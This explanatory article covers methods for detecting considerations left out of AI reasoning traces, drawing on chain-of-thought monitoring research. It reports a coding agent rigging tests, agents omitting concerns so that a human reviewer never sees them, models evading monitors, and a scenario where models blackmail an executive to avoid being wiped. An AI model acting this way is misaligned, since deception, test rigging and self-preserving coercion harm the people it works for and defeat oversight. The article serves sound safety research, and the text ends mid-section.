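# Resampling AI reasoning traces to find lines of thought that are systematically left out

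## Why one reasoning trace cannot show what was left out

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers a question or takes an action. Developers and outside evaluators read traces to check what a model is doing, often by having other models read them. In resampling, researchers run the model many times from the same point and examine the range of reasoning it produces. They do this partly to find considerations that never appear, meaning any reasons, doubts, risks or options that the model could have raised before it acted.

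Suppose a company lets an AI agent decide whether to release a new version of its software. The agent reads the list of changes and the test results, writes a page of reasoning about build times and version numbers, and approves the release. The reasoning doesn't mention what the release could do to users. From this one trace, we can't tell whether the agent usually mentions effects on users and left them out this time, or never mentions them.

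### How a model produces a trace

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The new token joins the text and the step repeats. The probability of a whole trace is therefore a product:

P(trace | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

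Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens in order. Each factor depends on the tokens before it, so one early draw can change everything that follows. An agent that happens to begin with the test results will probably keep discussing tests, but the same agent could have begun with the customers.

Two settings control how much sampled traces vary. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities, so a low temperature favors the most likely tokens more heavily. Top-p limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, which allows plenty of variation. They argue that a reasoning model defines a distribution over traces, and that a single trace is not enough to support claims about what causes the model's decisions.

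The final answer can also vary between runs. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 times whether the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, lies south of the Ajay River in India. It does, but the model answered no in 126 runs. Someone who read only one trace would have seen a confident argument for one answer and no sign of how often the model gave the other.

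The absence of a topic from one trace is even less informative than an answer. If the release agent raises harm to users in 30 percent of its traces, a reader who draws one trace will find no mention of it 70 percent of the time. If the agent never raises it, the reader will never find a mention, so one trace without a mention barely distinguishes the two cases.

### What a monitor can flag

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations. It describes a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's trace, together with other relevant information, and flags interactions that look suspicious or harmful. The operator can then block the response, substitute a safer action or investigate.

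Korbak and colleagues begin their case for monitoring with the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. While a transformer computes one token, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers, and it can return to the bottom only as a written token. A long calculation with many dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which acts as working memory. On easier tasks the model doesn't have to write its reasoning down, but it often does anyway. They call these the necessity and the propensity to think out loud, and they trust necessity more. They add that developers mostly reward the final result rather than the trace, so a trace can contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as a plan to cheat.

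Monitoring a reasoning trace works well when the model writes down its misbehavior. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), GPT-4o, an older chat model, read the output of a coding agent during the agent's training. The agent had to make every test in a partly finished code repository pass, and sometimes it rigged the tests instead. It often wrote this down in plain English, including the words "Let's hack". A monitor that could read the reasoning caught far more of the rigging than one that saw only the agent's actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) later extended the comparison to 24 test environments and reported that reading the trace helped substantially in almost every setting.

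Such a monitor would find nothing to flag in the release agent's trace. The trace contains only build times and version numbers, with no plan to cheat and no sentence that dismisses the users. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes a trace's legibility from its coverage, and this trace could be legible but have poor coverage. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that when a task does not require thinking out loud, monitoring can catch some misbehavior, but a benign-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety. Approving a release is such a task, since a model can write "approved" without any long calculation.

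Some safety arguments nevertheless depend on what a trace does not contain. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) sketches two kinds that use traces. In one, operators catch the system when it writes down a misaligned aim. In the other, testers search for such aims before deployment and find none. Both treat the absence of certain thoughts from the trace as strong evidence that the system does not have them. Schulz doubts this assumption because considerations missing from a trace can determine an answer, and proposes first showing that the system cannot do the dangerous thing without writing out its steps. The absence of a thought would then be some evidence, but it is hard to show that a decision as short as the release agent's requires written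 steps.

A monitor could in principle look for gaps as well as suspicious sentences, but language models have been poor at finding gaps. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked for the missing pieces. Three of the models also searched for inserted lines and scored at least 86 percent on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Their scores on omissions were 56.9 percent lower on average. Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the attention mechanism, which a transformer uses to draw on earlier parts of its input, because there is nothing at a gap to attend to. Marking the gaps with placeholders raised scores considerably.

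Those models are now old, but Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in models that check AI-written clinical notes against the transcript of a consultation. They measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below the intact version of the same note, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the figure was 0.79 to 0.94 when text had been added or altered and 0.50 to 0.63 when it had been omitted. Judges caught more omissions when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods caught only 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions.

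Someone checking a clinical note for omissions can at least use the transcript to list what the note should contain. There is no record of what the release agent should have considered, so anyone checking its reasoning for gaps has to get that list from somewhere else.

### Four reasons for an absence

The simplest explanation for why the agent didn't mention users is that they didn't matter to the decision, or that the agent knew of no reason to consider them. The release may be an internal build that no customer will install, or the crash reports may never have reached the agent. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, counts skipped steps, unmentioned assumptions and unacknowledged weak points as omissions in reasoning. But every trace also leaves out countless other things that nobody would want in it.

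A consideration can also shape the decision without appearing in the text. A trace that omits such an unverbalized influence is unfaithful by the standard in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), which requires stated reasoning to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives ordinary examples from Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, the model chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and wrote that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Another prompt asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29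 of 30 responses, and 27 of the 30 traces contained nothing about how to portray him. When the researchers replaced Wilson's name with a fictional one, the model portrayed the character as peace-seeking in only 3 of 30 responses.

The salt flat question is probably another example. When Arcuschin and colleagues reversed it and asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Gemini answered no in 198 of 200 runs. In one trace it correctly compared hemispheres. In a trace for the original question, it also answered no, but argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. It didn't mention the order of the place names in either trace. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change of wording might alter which facts a model recalls. They favor the explanation that the model is biased toward yes or no and then rationalizes that answer, partly because they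 could detect such biases in models' internal activations before the reasoning began. Experiments with planted hints have found similar omissions.

Training can make a model stop mentioning a topic. This is trained suppression, whether or not the model represents a goal of leaving the topic out. If a developer penalized every trace in which the release agent discussed risks at length, the agent would discuss them less, but its approvals might not change. When OpenAI penalized a coding agent for writing about cheating, the agent still cheated, though less often, and the monitor missed almost all of it.

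Strategic suppression depends on what the model expects to happen if it raises the matter. The release agent might leave out the users because mentioning them would send the release to a human reviewer, who would stop it. Removing the reviewer should end the omission if it is strategic, but a trained omission could persist. The concern has grown with the newest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its trace, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to.

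These explanations differ in what they leave inside the model. If the thought of harm to users influenced the approval, or if the agent withheld that thought, then the model's activations carried it in some form, and a researcher might recover it even though the model never wrote it down. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) documents a related mismatch in nine open-weight models, which often settled on an answer internally but kept writing as if they were still working it out. Follow-up questions can reveal some of what a model left unwritten. OpenAI asked models, with their original traces still in view, whether they had made meaningful use of a hint or done anything "sketchy". Monitors improved more when they could read the reasoning that the question prompted than when they saw only the reply.

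Even when a reasoning trace has left something out, it is difficult to recover. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read a model's activations. None of them helped a second model predict, better than it could from the transcript alone, which prompt changes would alter the first model's behavior.

If the agent never thought about users, no tool can recover the thought. An evaluator who later asks whether it considered them will get some reasoning about users, but the agent will have produced it in response to the question. Training that suppresses a consideration may remove it altogether, or may remove only the words and leave its influence, and the trace looks the same in both cases.

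### Resampling, perturbation and forced continuation

Researchers can tell these cases apart by resampling. They hold a prefix fixed, which can be the prompt alone or the prompt plus part of the reasoning, and sample everything after it again. Macar and colleagues drew 100 continuations from each sentence they studied. For the release agent, an evaluator could repeat the same approval 200 times and have a grader, a language model that labels each trace, count the traces that mention harm to users. The grader only has to decide whether each trace contains a given consideration, which is easier than the open search for gaps that the judges of Fox and colleagues failed at. The total shows how often the consideration is missing, but even if no trace mentions it, the model may still raise it at a low rate.

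Perturbation is a controlled change to the prompt, the evidence or the stated audience. For example, the evaluator might add a report that the last version deleted some customers' photographs, then sample again. If the agent now writes about users in nearly every run, it can bring them up, and it may have left them out earlier because of what it had been told. If it rejects the release but still writes only about build times, the report influenced the decision without appearing in the trace.

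Karvonen and colleagues automate this procedure, which works even on models that write no trace. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. After an investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. In their tests, they count an edit as changing a behavior if the behavior's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, count it as leaving the behavior unchanged if the rate moves by 15 or less, and exclude the cases in between.

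Forced continuation, or prefilling, means placing words in the model's reasoning and letting it continue from them. An evaluator could start the agent's trace with "Before I approve this, what happens to users if the update fails?" The agent might work through the question and hold the release, or answer it briefly and return to version numbers. Either result shows how the model handles the question once it is in the trace, but not whether the model would have raised it unprompted. Inserted text is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if it would not have. A model may ignore an off-policy sentence merely because it does not fit.

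### Absent compared with what?

To say that the release agent leaves out harm to users, an evaluator needs to know the baseline rate at which the agent would mention it if nothing were holding it back. Nobody can observe that rate directly, so the evaluator has to estimate it from a comparison condition, such as the same agent with clearer evidence of harm, the same agent without a reviewer, a version of the model from before some stage of training, or a different model with the same files. The evaluator could also use a list of the points an experienced release manager would check.

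The comparisons can disagree. A release manager might mention harm to users every time, while a second model mentions it in only one trace out of twenty. The agent's omission would then seem unusual compared with the manager's reasoning but not with the second model's. Each comparison also relies on an assumption. The second model may know more about software failures than the agent does, and a prompt that spells out the harm may introduce a thought the agent would never have had otherwise.

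## What many samples can and cannot show about something never said

Suppose an evaluator samples the release agent's decision 100 times from the same prompt, and none of the traces mentions harm to users. If the agent does mention it at some rate p and the traces are independent, each trace leaves the matter out with probability 1 − p, and all n traces leave it out with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set an upper bound on p by finding the rate at which n blanks in a row would have only a 5 percent chance:

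(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a line of thought appears in none of 100 traces, the exact 95 percent upper bound on its probability of appearing in a trace is 2.95 percent. The bound is 13.9 percent for 20 traces and 0.3 percent for 1,000. A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates the bound by dividing 3 by the number of traces.

Medical researchers use the same bound when nobody in a small trial has a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, apply it to cisplatin, a cancer drug that can cause irreversible hearing loss in up to 31 percent of patients. If seven patients take a protective treatment with the drug and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90 percent confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 28 percent. That bound is lower than 31 percent but still high,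 and Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless.

A count of zero is weakest as evidence of absence when the event is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand has a 59 percent chance of giving no harmful responses on a benchmark of 520 prompts. An agent that mentioned users in one trace out of a thousand would be just as likely to produce 520 traces that never mention them.

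The evaluator only has to show that the agent's rate is well below the baseline rate, not that it is zero. If the baseline rate b is 30 percent, an agent that raised the thought at that rate would produce 20 blanks in 20 samples with probability (1 − b)²⁰ = 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. Veterinary authorities use the same reasoning to certify that a country's cattle are free of an infection. They can't test every animal, so they choose a "design prevalence", a low level that the infection would reach or exceed if it were present, and calculate how likely their sample would be to miss an infection at that level. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that the authorities have to assume this prevalence because they can't estimate it from data with no positive results. The evaluator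 can't estimate the baseline from the blanks either. If the true baseline were 5 percent, 20 blanks would occur 36 percent of the time and would be very weak evidence that the agent was leaving the thought out.

### Explanations that predict the same blanks

Once the evaluator has ruled out the baseline rate, several explanations for the absence remain. Suppose the evaluator starts with three hypotheses about the release agent. Under "normal", nothing holds the agent back, and it mentions harm to users in 30 percent of traces. Under "innocent absence", it knows of no reason to think about users and mentions harm to them in 1 percent. Under "strategic absence", it avoids the subject because a mention would send the release to a reviewer, and it also mentions harm to users in 1 percent. Before sampling, the evaluator gives these hypotheses probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent. Bayes' rule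 multiplies each prior by the chance of the observed result under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to add up to one.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of 20 blanks | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.2% |
| Innocent absence | 0.25 | 0.818 | 0.2045 | 83% |
| Strategic absence | 0.05 | 0.818 | 0.0409 | 17% |

Ruling out "normal" more than tripled the probability of strategic absence, but it raised the probability of innocent absence by the same factor. The increase is therefore not evidence of suppression. Innocent absence is still five times as likely as strategic absence, as it was before the evaluator drew any traces, and another 2,000 blanks wouldn't change that ratio.

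In Kaur's general formula, if two hypotheses predict an event at rates q₁ and q₀, then n trials without the event multiply the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ. When the rates are equal, this factor is 1 for every n, so the trials don't change the odds.

To separate the two, the evaluator needs a perturbation under which they predict different rates. Suppose the prompt now states that no human will review the release. If the absence was strategic, the evaluator expects the agent to mention users in 20 percent of traces. If it was innocent, the rate should stay low. The evaluator allows for 5 percent rather than 1, because the new sentence could itself make the agent think about what a reviewer would have checked. Starting from the posteriors above, 20 new traces would give these results:

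| Traces of 20 that mention users | Probability that the absence was strategic |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 4 | 76% |

Twenty traces from the original prompt could not change the ratio at all, while 20 from the altered prompt can nearly settle the question. Kaur makes a similar comparison for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. If a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, one failed campaign is as much evidence that a model is safe as about 4,400 clean results on a benchmark where unsafe models misbehave 0.1 percent of the time and safe ones 0.05 percent.

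The calculation's weak point is its two assumed rates. If removing the reviewer made even an innocent agent discuss users 20 percent of the time, four mentions would not be evidence of strategy. Kaur recommends measuring such rates with a positive control, a reference model known to have the property in question. For the release agent, this could be a copy that the evaluators have instructed not to mention users when a reviewer is present.

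### Where the baseline comes from

An evaluator who estimates a baseline by sampling also has to allow for chance in that estimate. If 6 of 20 comparison traces mention harm to users, the estimate is 30 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 54 percent. If the true rate is 12 percent, the chance that none of 20 traces from the agent mentions harm is about 8 percent, about a hundred times the chance if the rate is 30 percent. More comparison traces would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't correct for an unsuitable comparison.

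| Comparison | What the evaluator collects | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Another context | Traces from the same model with clearer evidence of harm, or without a reviewer | The change doesn't itself suggest the missing thought |
| A fresh instance | Answers from a new run of the model that sees the files but has no task to finish | Asking about the files doesn't produce concerns that the agent would never have had at work |
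| An earlier checkpoint | Traces from a copy saved before some stage of training | That stage didn't also change what the model knows or how much it writes |
| Another model | Traces from a different model with the same prompt | It knows as much about the task and hasn't learned the same omission |
| Human experts | A list of points that the decision calls for | The list is complete, and a capable model would normally write such points down |

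A fresh instance has the same knowledge as the agent, so it is a good check on whether the agent could have recognized the danger. Anthropic compared in-context and out-of-context readings when it investigated an incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5. But the two runs differ in pressure and attention. The agent may be 50 steps into a job, with the crash reports far back in its input, while the fresh instance has little else to read.

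Earlier checkpoints come closest to isolating the effect of training. They are less useful for an omission learned before the earliest available checkpoint, and outside evaluators usually have no access to them. Different models can also share an omission, since developers train them on much of the same text. If every available model fails to consider users when it approves software, the agent will look normal by comparison.

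Expert lists don't depend on any model, but they take a lot of work to write. For *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, and a second expert reviewed each scenario's list. The lists were supposed to cover every important consideration. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) gave models the experts' task of writing these criteria, then checked whether the models had added relevant considerations that the human lists omitted. Any expert list probably has some gaps.

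An expert's list of essential considerations also doesn't include how often an unhindered model would mention each one. An expert may consider harm to users essential to every release decision, but an unhindered model might not mention it every time. If the model never mentions an item on the list, the evaluator has found a deficiency in its reasoning. To show that something is holding the item back, the evaluator still needs a comparison that establishes how often the item would otherwise appear.

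### When the grader misses mentions

All these calculations assume that the evaluator can tell which traces mention harm to users. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thorough a trial's detection methods were whenever it found no harmful effects. Here the detection method is the grader, and if it misses mentions of harm, harm can appear to be left out of traces that do mention it.

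Simple keyword searches miss paraphrases. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used words such as "professor" and "expert" to find traces in which a model acknowledged a hint from an authority. That kind of search would miss a trace describing the person asking as knowledgeable. A search of the release agent's traces for "users" would miss "people could lose their photos" and would wrongly count a remark about user accounts on the build server.

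Language models handle paraphrase better than pattern matchers do, but they can differ in what they count as a mention. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three graders on 10,276 traces in which models had changed their answer to match a misleading hint. A pattern matcher classified 74.4 percent of the traces as acknowledging the hint. The figure was 82.6 percent when the matcher was backed by three language models, and 69.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Agreement was lowest for hints that invited the model to defer to someone's opinion, where the combined system and Sonnet had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.06 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Only the combined system found an acknowledgment in 883 of those traces, and only Sonnet found one in 2.

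Young attributes much of this to a difference in standards. The pattern matcher looked for any mention of the hint, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The same choice arises for the release agent, since "Users should be fine" mentions users even if the agent never weighed their interests. *Position* (2026) raises this problem about evaluations of moral reasoning, which can reward a model for listing considerations that it never integrates. A grader that accepts any mention will miss some cases where the model did not really deliberate, and a strict grader may report an absence when the subject came up briefly.

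A zero can also come from the way evaluators have connected their tools. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food orders. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human review confirmed 23 defects. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the language model acting as judge wrote notes about suspected bugs for 125. Its scoring sheet had only three categories, so it filed nearly all the notes about carts and order confirmations under "brand voice". The software that decided whether a conversation passed never read those scores.

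When a grader's error rates are known, an evaluator can correct a nonzero count. Sensitivity is the share of real mentions that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of traces without a mention that it correctly leaves unflagged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that dates from 1978:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

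In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 when it judged whether two points from scientific reviews were similar. If a grader with the same error rates flags 16 of 200 release traces (8 percent) as mentioning users, the rate corrected for those errors is 5.7 percent. If the agent never mentioned users, the grader would still flag about six of the 200 traces by mistake.

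When the count is zero, the formula gives a zero or negative rate, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it can't recover anything from a detector that flags nothing. The evaluator can still widen the upper bound on the true rate by dividing it by the grader's sensitivity. After 100 unflagged traces, this raises the bound from 2.95 percent to 3.4 percent if the sensitivity is 0.871, and to nearly 15 percent if it is 0.2, which is about the share of problems that the food-ordering gate caught.

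To measure the grader's sensitivity, people have to label traces that contain the consideration, but the agent under study may not produce any. The evaluator can take them from a comparison condition or write them by hand, but must then assume that the grader would do equally well on the agent's own wording. False positives are easier to handle because the evaluator can read every flagged trace. Meletis and colleagues note that veterinary programs often treat specificity as perfect because someone investigates every positive test.

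Running the same grader again helps little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

### Traces that resemble one another

Separate traces from one fixed prompt are independent draws, but only from that prompt's distribution. If the evaluator draws 20 traces for each of ten releases and none of the 200 mentions users, the rule of three suggests that fewer than 1.5 percent of traces would mention them. But the agent might discuss users in nearly every trace for some releases and in none for others. In that case the evaluator has effectively made ten observations, and up to 26 percent of releases could still prompt a mention.

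Most cases lie between these extremes. Statisticians describe them with the intraclass correlation ρ, which measures how much more alike two answers to the same prompt are than two answers to different prompts. With m answers per prompt, the effective number of observations is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same correction for repeated sampling from a model. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers held about as much information as 407 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of answers to one prompt would tell us less about prompts in general than four independent observations.

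Kaur cautions that the effective number is only an approximation when used in the zero-count formula. But the direction of the error is certain, because correlation always makes a run of blanks more likely.

A shared prefix has a similar effect. If the evaluator keeps the first half of a trace, in which the agent has already settled on version numbers as its topic, 100 continuations that never mention users show only what the agent does from that point. It might have discussed users more often if it had started again from the prompt.

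### Considerations that nobody thought to look for

So far the evaluator has known which consideration to look for before reading the traces. Someone who chooses one after reading them can always find a striking omission. A long list of considerations also produces false alarms, even if it is fixed in advance. If the agent has a 14 percent chance of raising each of 100 considerations in any given trace, about five will be missing from all of the first 20 traces by chance. An automated search over many candidates, like those researchers have applied to hiring decisions, therefore needs a stricter threshold for each one. With resampling, the evaluator can also easily guard against false alarms by choosing candidates from one batch of traces and testing them on a new batch.

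An evaluator may also want to know whether the traces drawn so far cover everything the agent tends to raise. Suppose the evaluator labels the main reason for approval in each of 200 traces and finds 14 kinds of reason, six of which appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, gives the chance that the next trace will contain a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen once by the number of traces, which here gives 6/200, or 3 percent. This works because if new kinds were still common, many of those found so far would have appeared only once.

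This estimate is very accurate on average, but a single result can be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a bound on its error for independent samples. With 95 percent confidence, the error is at most about 36 percentage points for 200 samples and 5 for 10,000, though it will usually be much smaller.

A related method estimates how many kinds are missing. Spangher, Ho and colleagues use it in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search has yet to find. If f₁ kinds appear once and f₂ appear twice, there are at least about f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)) unseen kinds. For the release agent, this is 6 × 5/(2 × 4), or roughly four more. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) extrapolates further, estimating how much unexpressed knowledge would emerge from a model if researchers sampled it many more times.

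None of these methods can detect a consideration that the agent never raises. A consideration with zero probability adds nothing to the chance that the next trace will contain something new. The estimate would be 3 percent whether the agent had no reason to think about users or had a policy of keeping quiet about them. The kinds of consideration not yet seen might also all be trivial, such as a spelling mistake in the change list. Spangher and colleagues state the same limit on their own estimates, which cover what their sampling process has not yet drawn but not what no process could find. An evaluator with a Good–Turing estimate near zero may therefore have seen nearly everything the agent will say and still be missing the most important consideration.

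The estimate also fails if the evaluator counts sentences instead of traces. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) describes a process that picks an item from a huge set, outputs it at least twice in a row, and then picks another. Almost nothing appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is close to zero. But if each item is equally likely to appear two or three times in a row, the next item is new about 40 percent of the time. A reasoning model often returns to the same consideration several times within a trace, so the evaluator should count it at most once per trace.

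### Grouping sentences across traces

To count kinds of consideration, the evaluator has to decide which sentences express the same one, which is impractical to do by hand for thousands of traces. *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) converted every sentence in its traces into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used a clustering algorithm to group nearby sentences. It then calculated how often the sentences in each cluster came from traces with a correct answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a language model read examples from each cluster and wrote a title and a description of what did and didn't belong in it. A grader could use such descriptions to label new traces.

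Some researchers call a large collection of traces for one prompt a "global chain of thought". In one project, they drew 1,000 traces per prompt, cut them into short pieces and grouped pieces with similar meanings, using a language model to decide borderline cases. Their first version merged any two pieces that were similar enough, so unrelated ideas ended up in the same cluster through long chains of slightly similar pieces. They then required each piece to resemble all the others in its initial cluster. The resulting clusters helped predict how often an unfinished trace would end in the right answer. Across six test puzzles, these predictions were about as good as those Gemini 3 Pro made after reading 20 sample traces, but neither method was very accurate.

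The breadth of the clusters affects what an evaluator can find. If a broad cluster about the effects of a release groups "the update could delete people's photos" with remarks about server load, it will still contain remarks when no trace mentions users. Very narrow clusters split one consideration into many that each appear only once, which inflates the Good–Turing estimate.

Clustering only the agent's traces can't reveal a consideration that none of them mention, because every cluster contains at least one sentence. The evaluator can instead pool them with traces from a comparison condition, such as another model given the same files. If a cluster contains sentences only from the comparison traces, the agent may be leaving that consideration out. The evaluator can then draw new traces from the agent and count how many mention it.

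## Removing and transplanting sentences: the blackmail and hinted-question experiments

Counting mentions shows how often a consideration appears, but not whether it affects the decision. The release agent might mention harm to users in a third of its traces and approve the release just as often in those traces as in the others. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of a sentence by removing it and letting the model continue. *Thought Branches* (Macar and colleagues, ICLR 2026), by many of the same researchers, develops the method further. Both papers study sentences that the model wrote, so an evaluator has to adapt their methods to study sentences that the model left out.

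### Measuring the effect of one sentence

To see how a model's answer develops, Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence of its trace, added words that forced a final answer, and repeated this 100 times per sentence. If the answers changed after a particular sentence, that sentence seemed to matter. But an early sentence may start a calculation that the model finishes only thirty sentences later. If the model is stopped before it finishes the calculation, this test misses the early sentence's effect on the answer.

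Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish. For each sentence Sᵢ, they sampled 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 from the point just before it, where the model wrote a new sentence Tᵢ. Some of the new sentences repeated the old one in different words, so they set those runs aside and compared the final answers in the rest. They call the result counterfactual importance:

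importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here A is the final answer when Sᵢ stays, A′ is the final answer after resampling, and Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. To judge this, they compared the sentences' embeddings and counted two sentences as different if their similarity was below the median for the dataset. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical:

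D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

Suppose the release agent approves the release 90 percent of the time after writing "All tests pass, so the risk is low", but only 60 percent of the time when it writes something different at that point. The sentence's importance is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

In one example, a small reasoning model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20 but wrongly counts a leading zero. In sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, which led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed that the chance of a correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then jumped at sentence 13. The jump didn't appear in the forced answers, because at sentence 13 the model had proposed the conversion but not yet carried it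 out.

Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 traces on ten hard math problems. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt generally affected the answer more than sentences containing calculations, although calculations were the most common type. In a post about the work, Bogdan and Macar warn that people who only read a trace will often miss its most important sentences.

The method takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so measuring every sentence in one trace would take more than 14,000 continuations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also criticizes the method for being less local than masking a sentence and leaving the rest of the trace unchanged. Because the model rewrites everything after a sentence, the measured effect includes that sentence's indirect effects through the later text. This total effect is probably the right one to measure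 for an evaluator who wants to know how a missing thought would have affected a decision.

### Ideas that return after removal

Removing a sentence once may not be enough, because a reasoning model often expresses the same idea again later. If the release agent would have written about the passing tests at some point anyway, deleting its first remark about them changes little. The remark then gets a low score even if the agent's decision depends on the tests. Macar and colleagues dealt with this by removing an idea as many times as it came back:

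1. Resample the trace from the position of the target sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new continuation that is closest in meaning to the target.
3. If it is similar enough to count as the same idea, resample from that sentence and add one to the count.
4. Stop when the new continuation contains no close match.

The final count is the sentence's resilience. A passing remark might disappear after one removal, while an idea that the model depends on may return many times. Macar and colleagues then measured importance using only the runs in which the idea had stayed away:

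importance⁺⁺(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

This formula differs from the earlier one only in its condition, which now covers every sentence from position i to the end of the trace. An evaluator would want a similar comparison for a missing consideration, but here the researchers removed the content themselves, so they knew exactly what was missing and why.

### The blackmail study

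Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a fictional scenario that Anthropic researchers had designed to test whether models would act against their employers. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a consulting firm. Its inbox shows that the firm will wipe it in about seven minutes, at 5 p.m., and that only the chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, can stop this. Other emails show that Johnson is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose him unless he cancels the wipe.

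Traces that end in blackmail often contain statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which suggests that the model blackmailed Johnson to save itself. To test this, the researchers collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labeled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage or making a plan.

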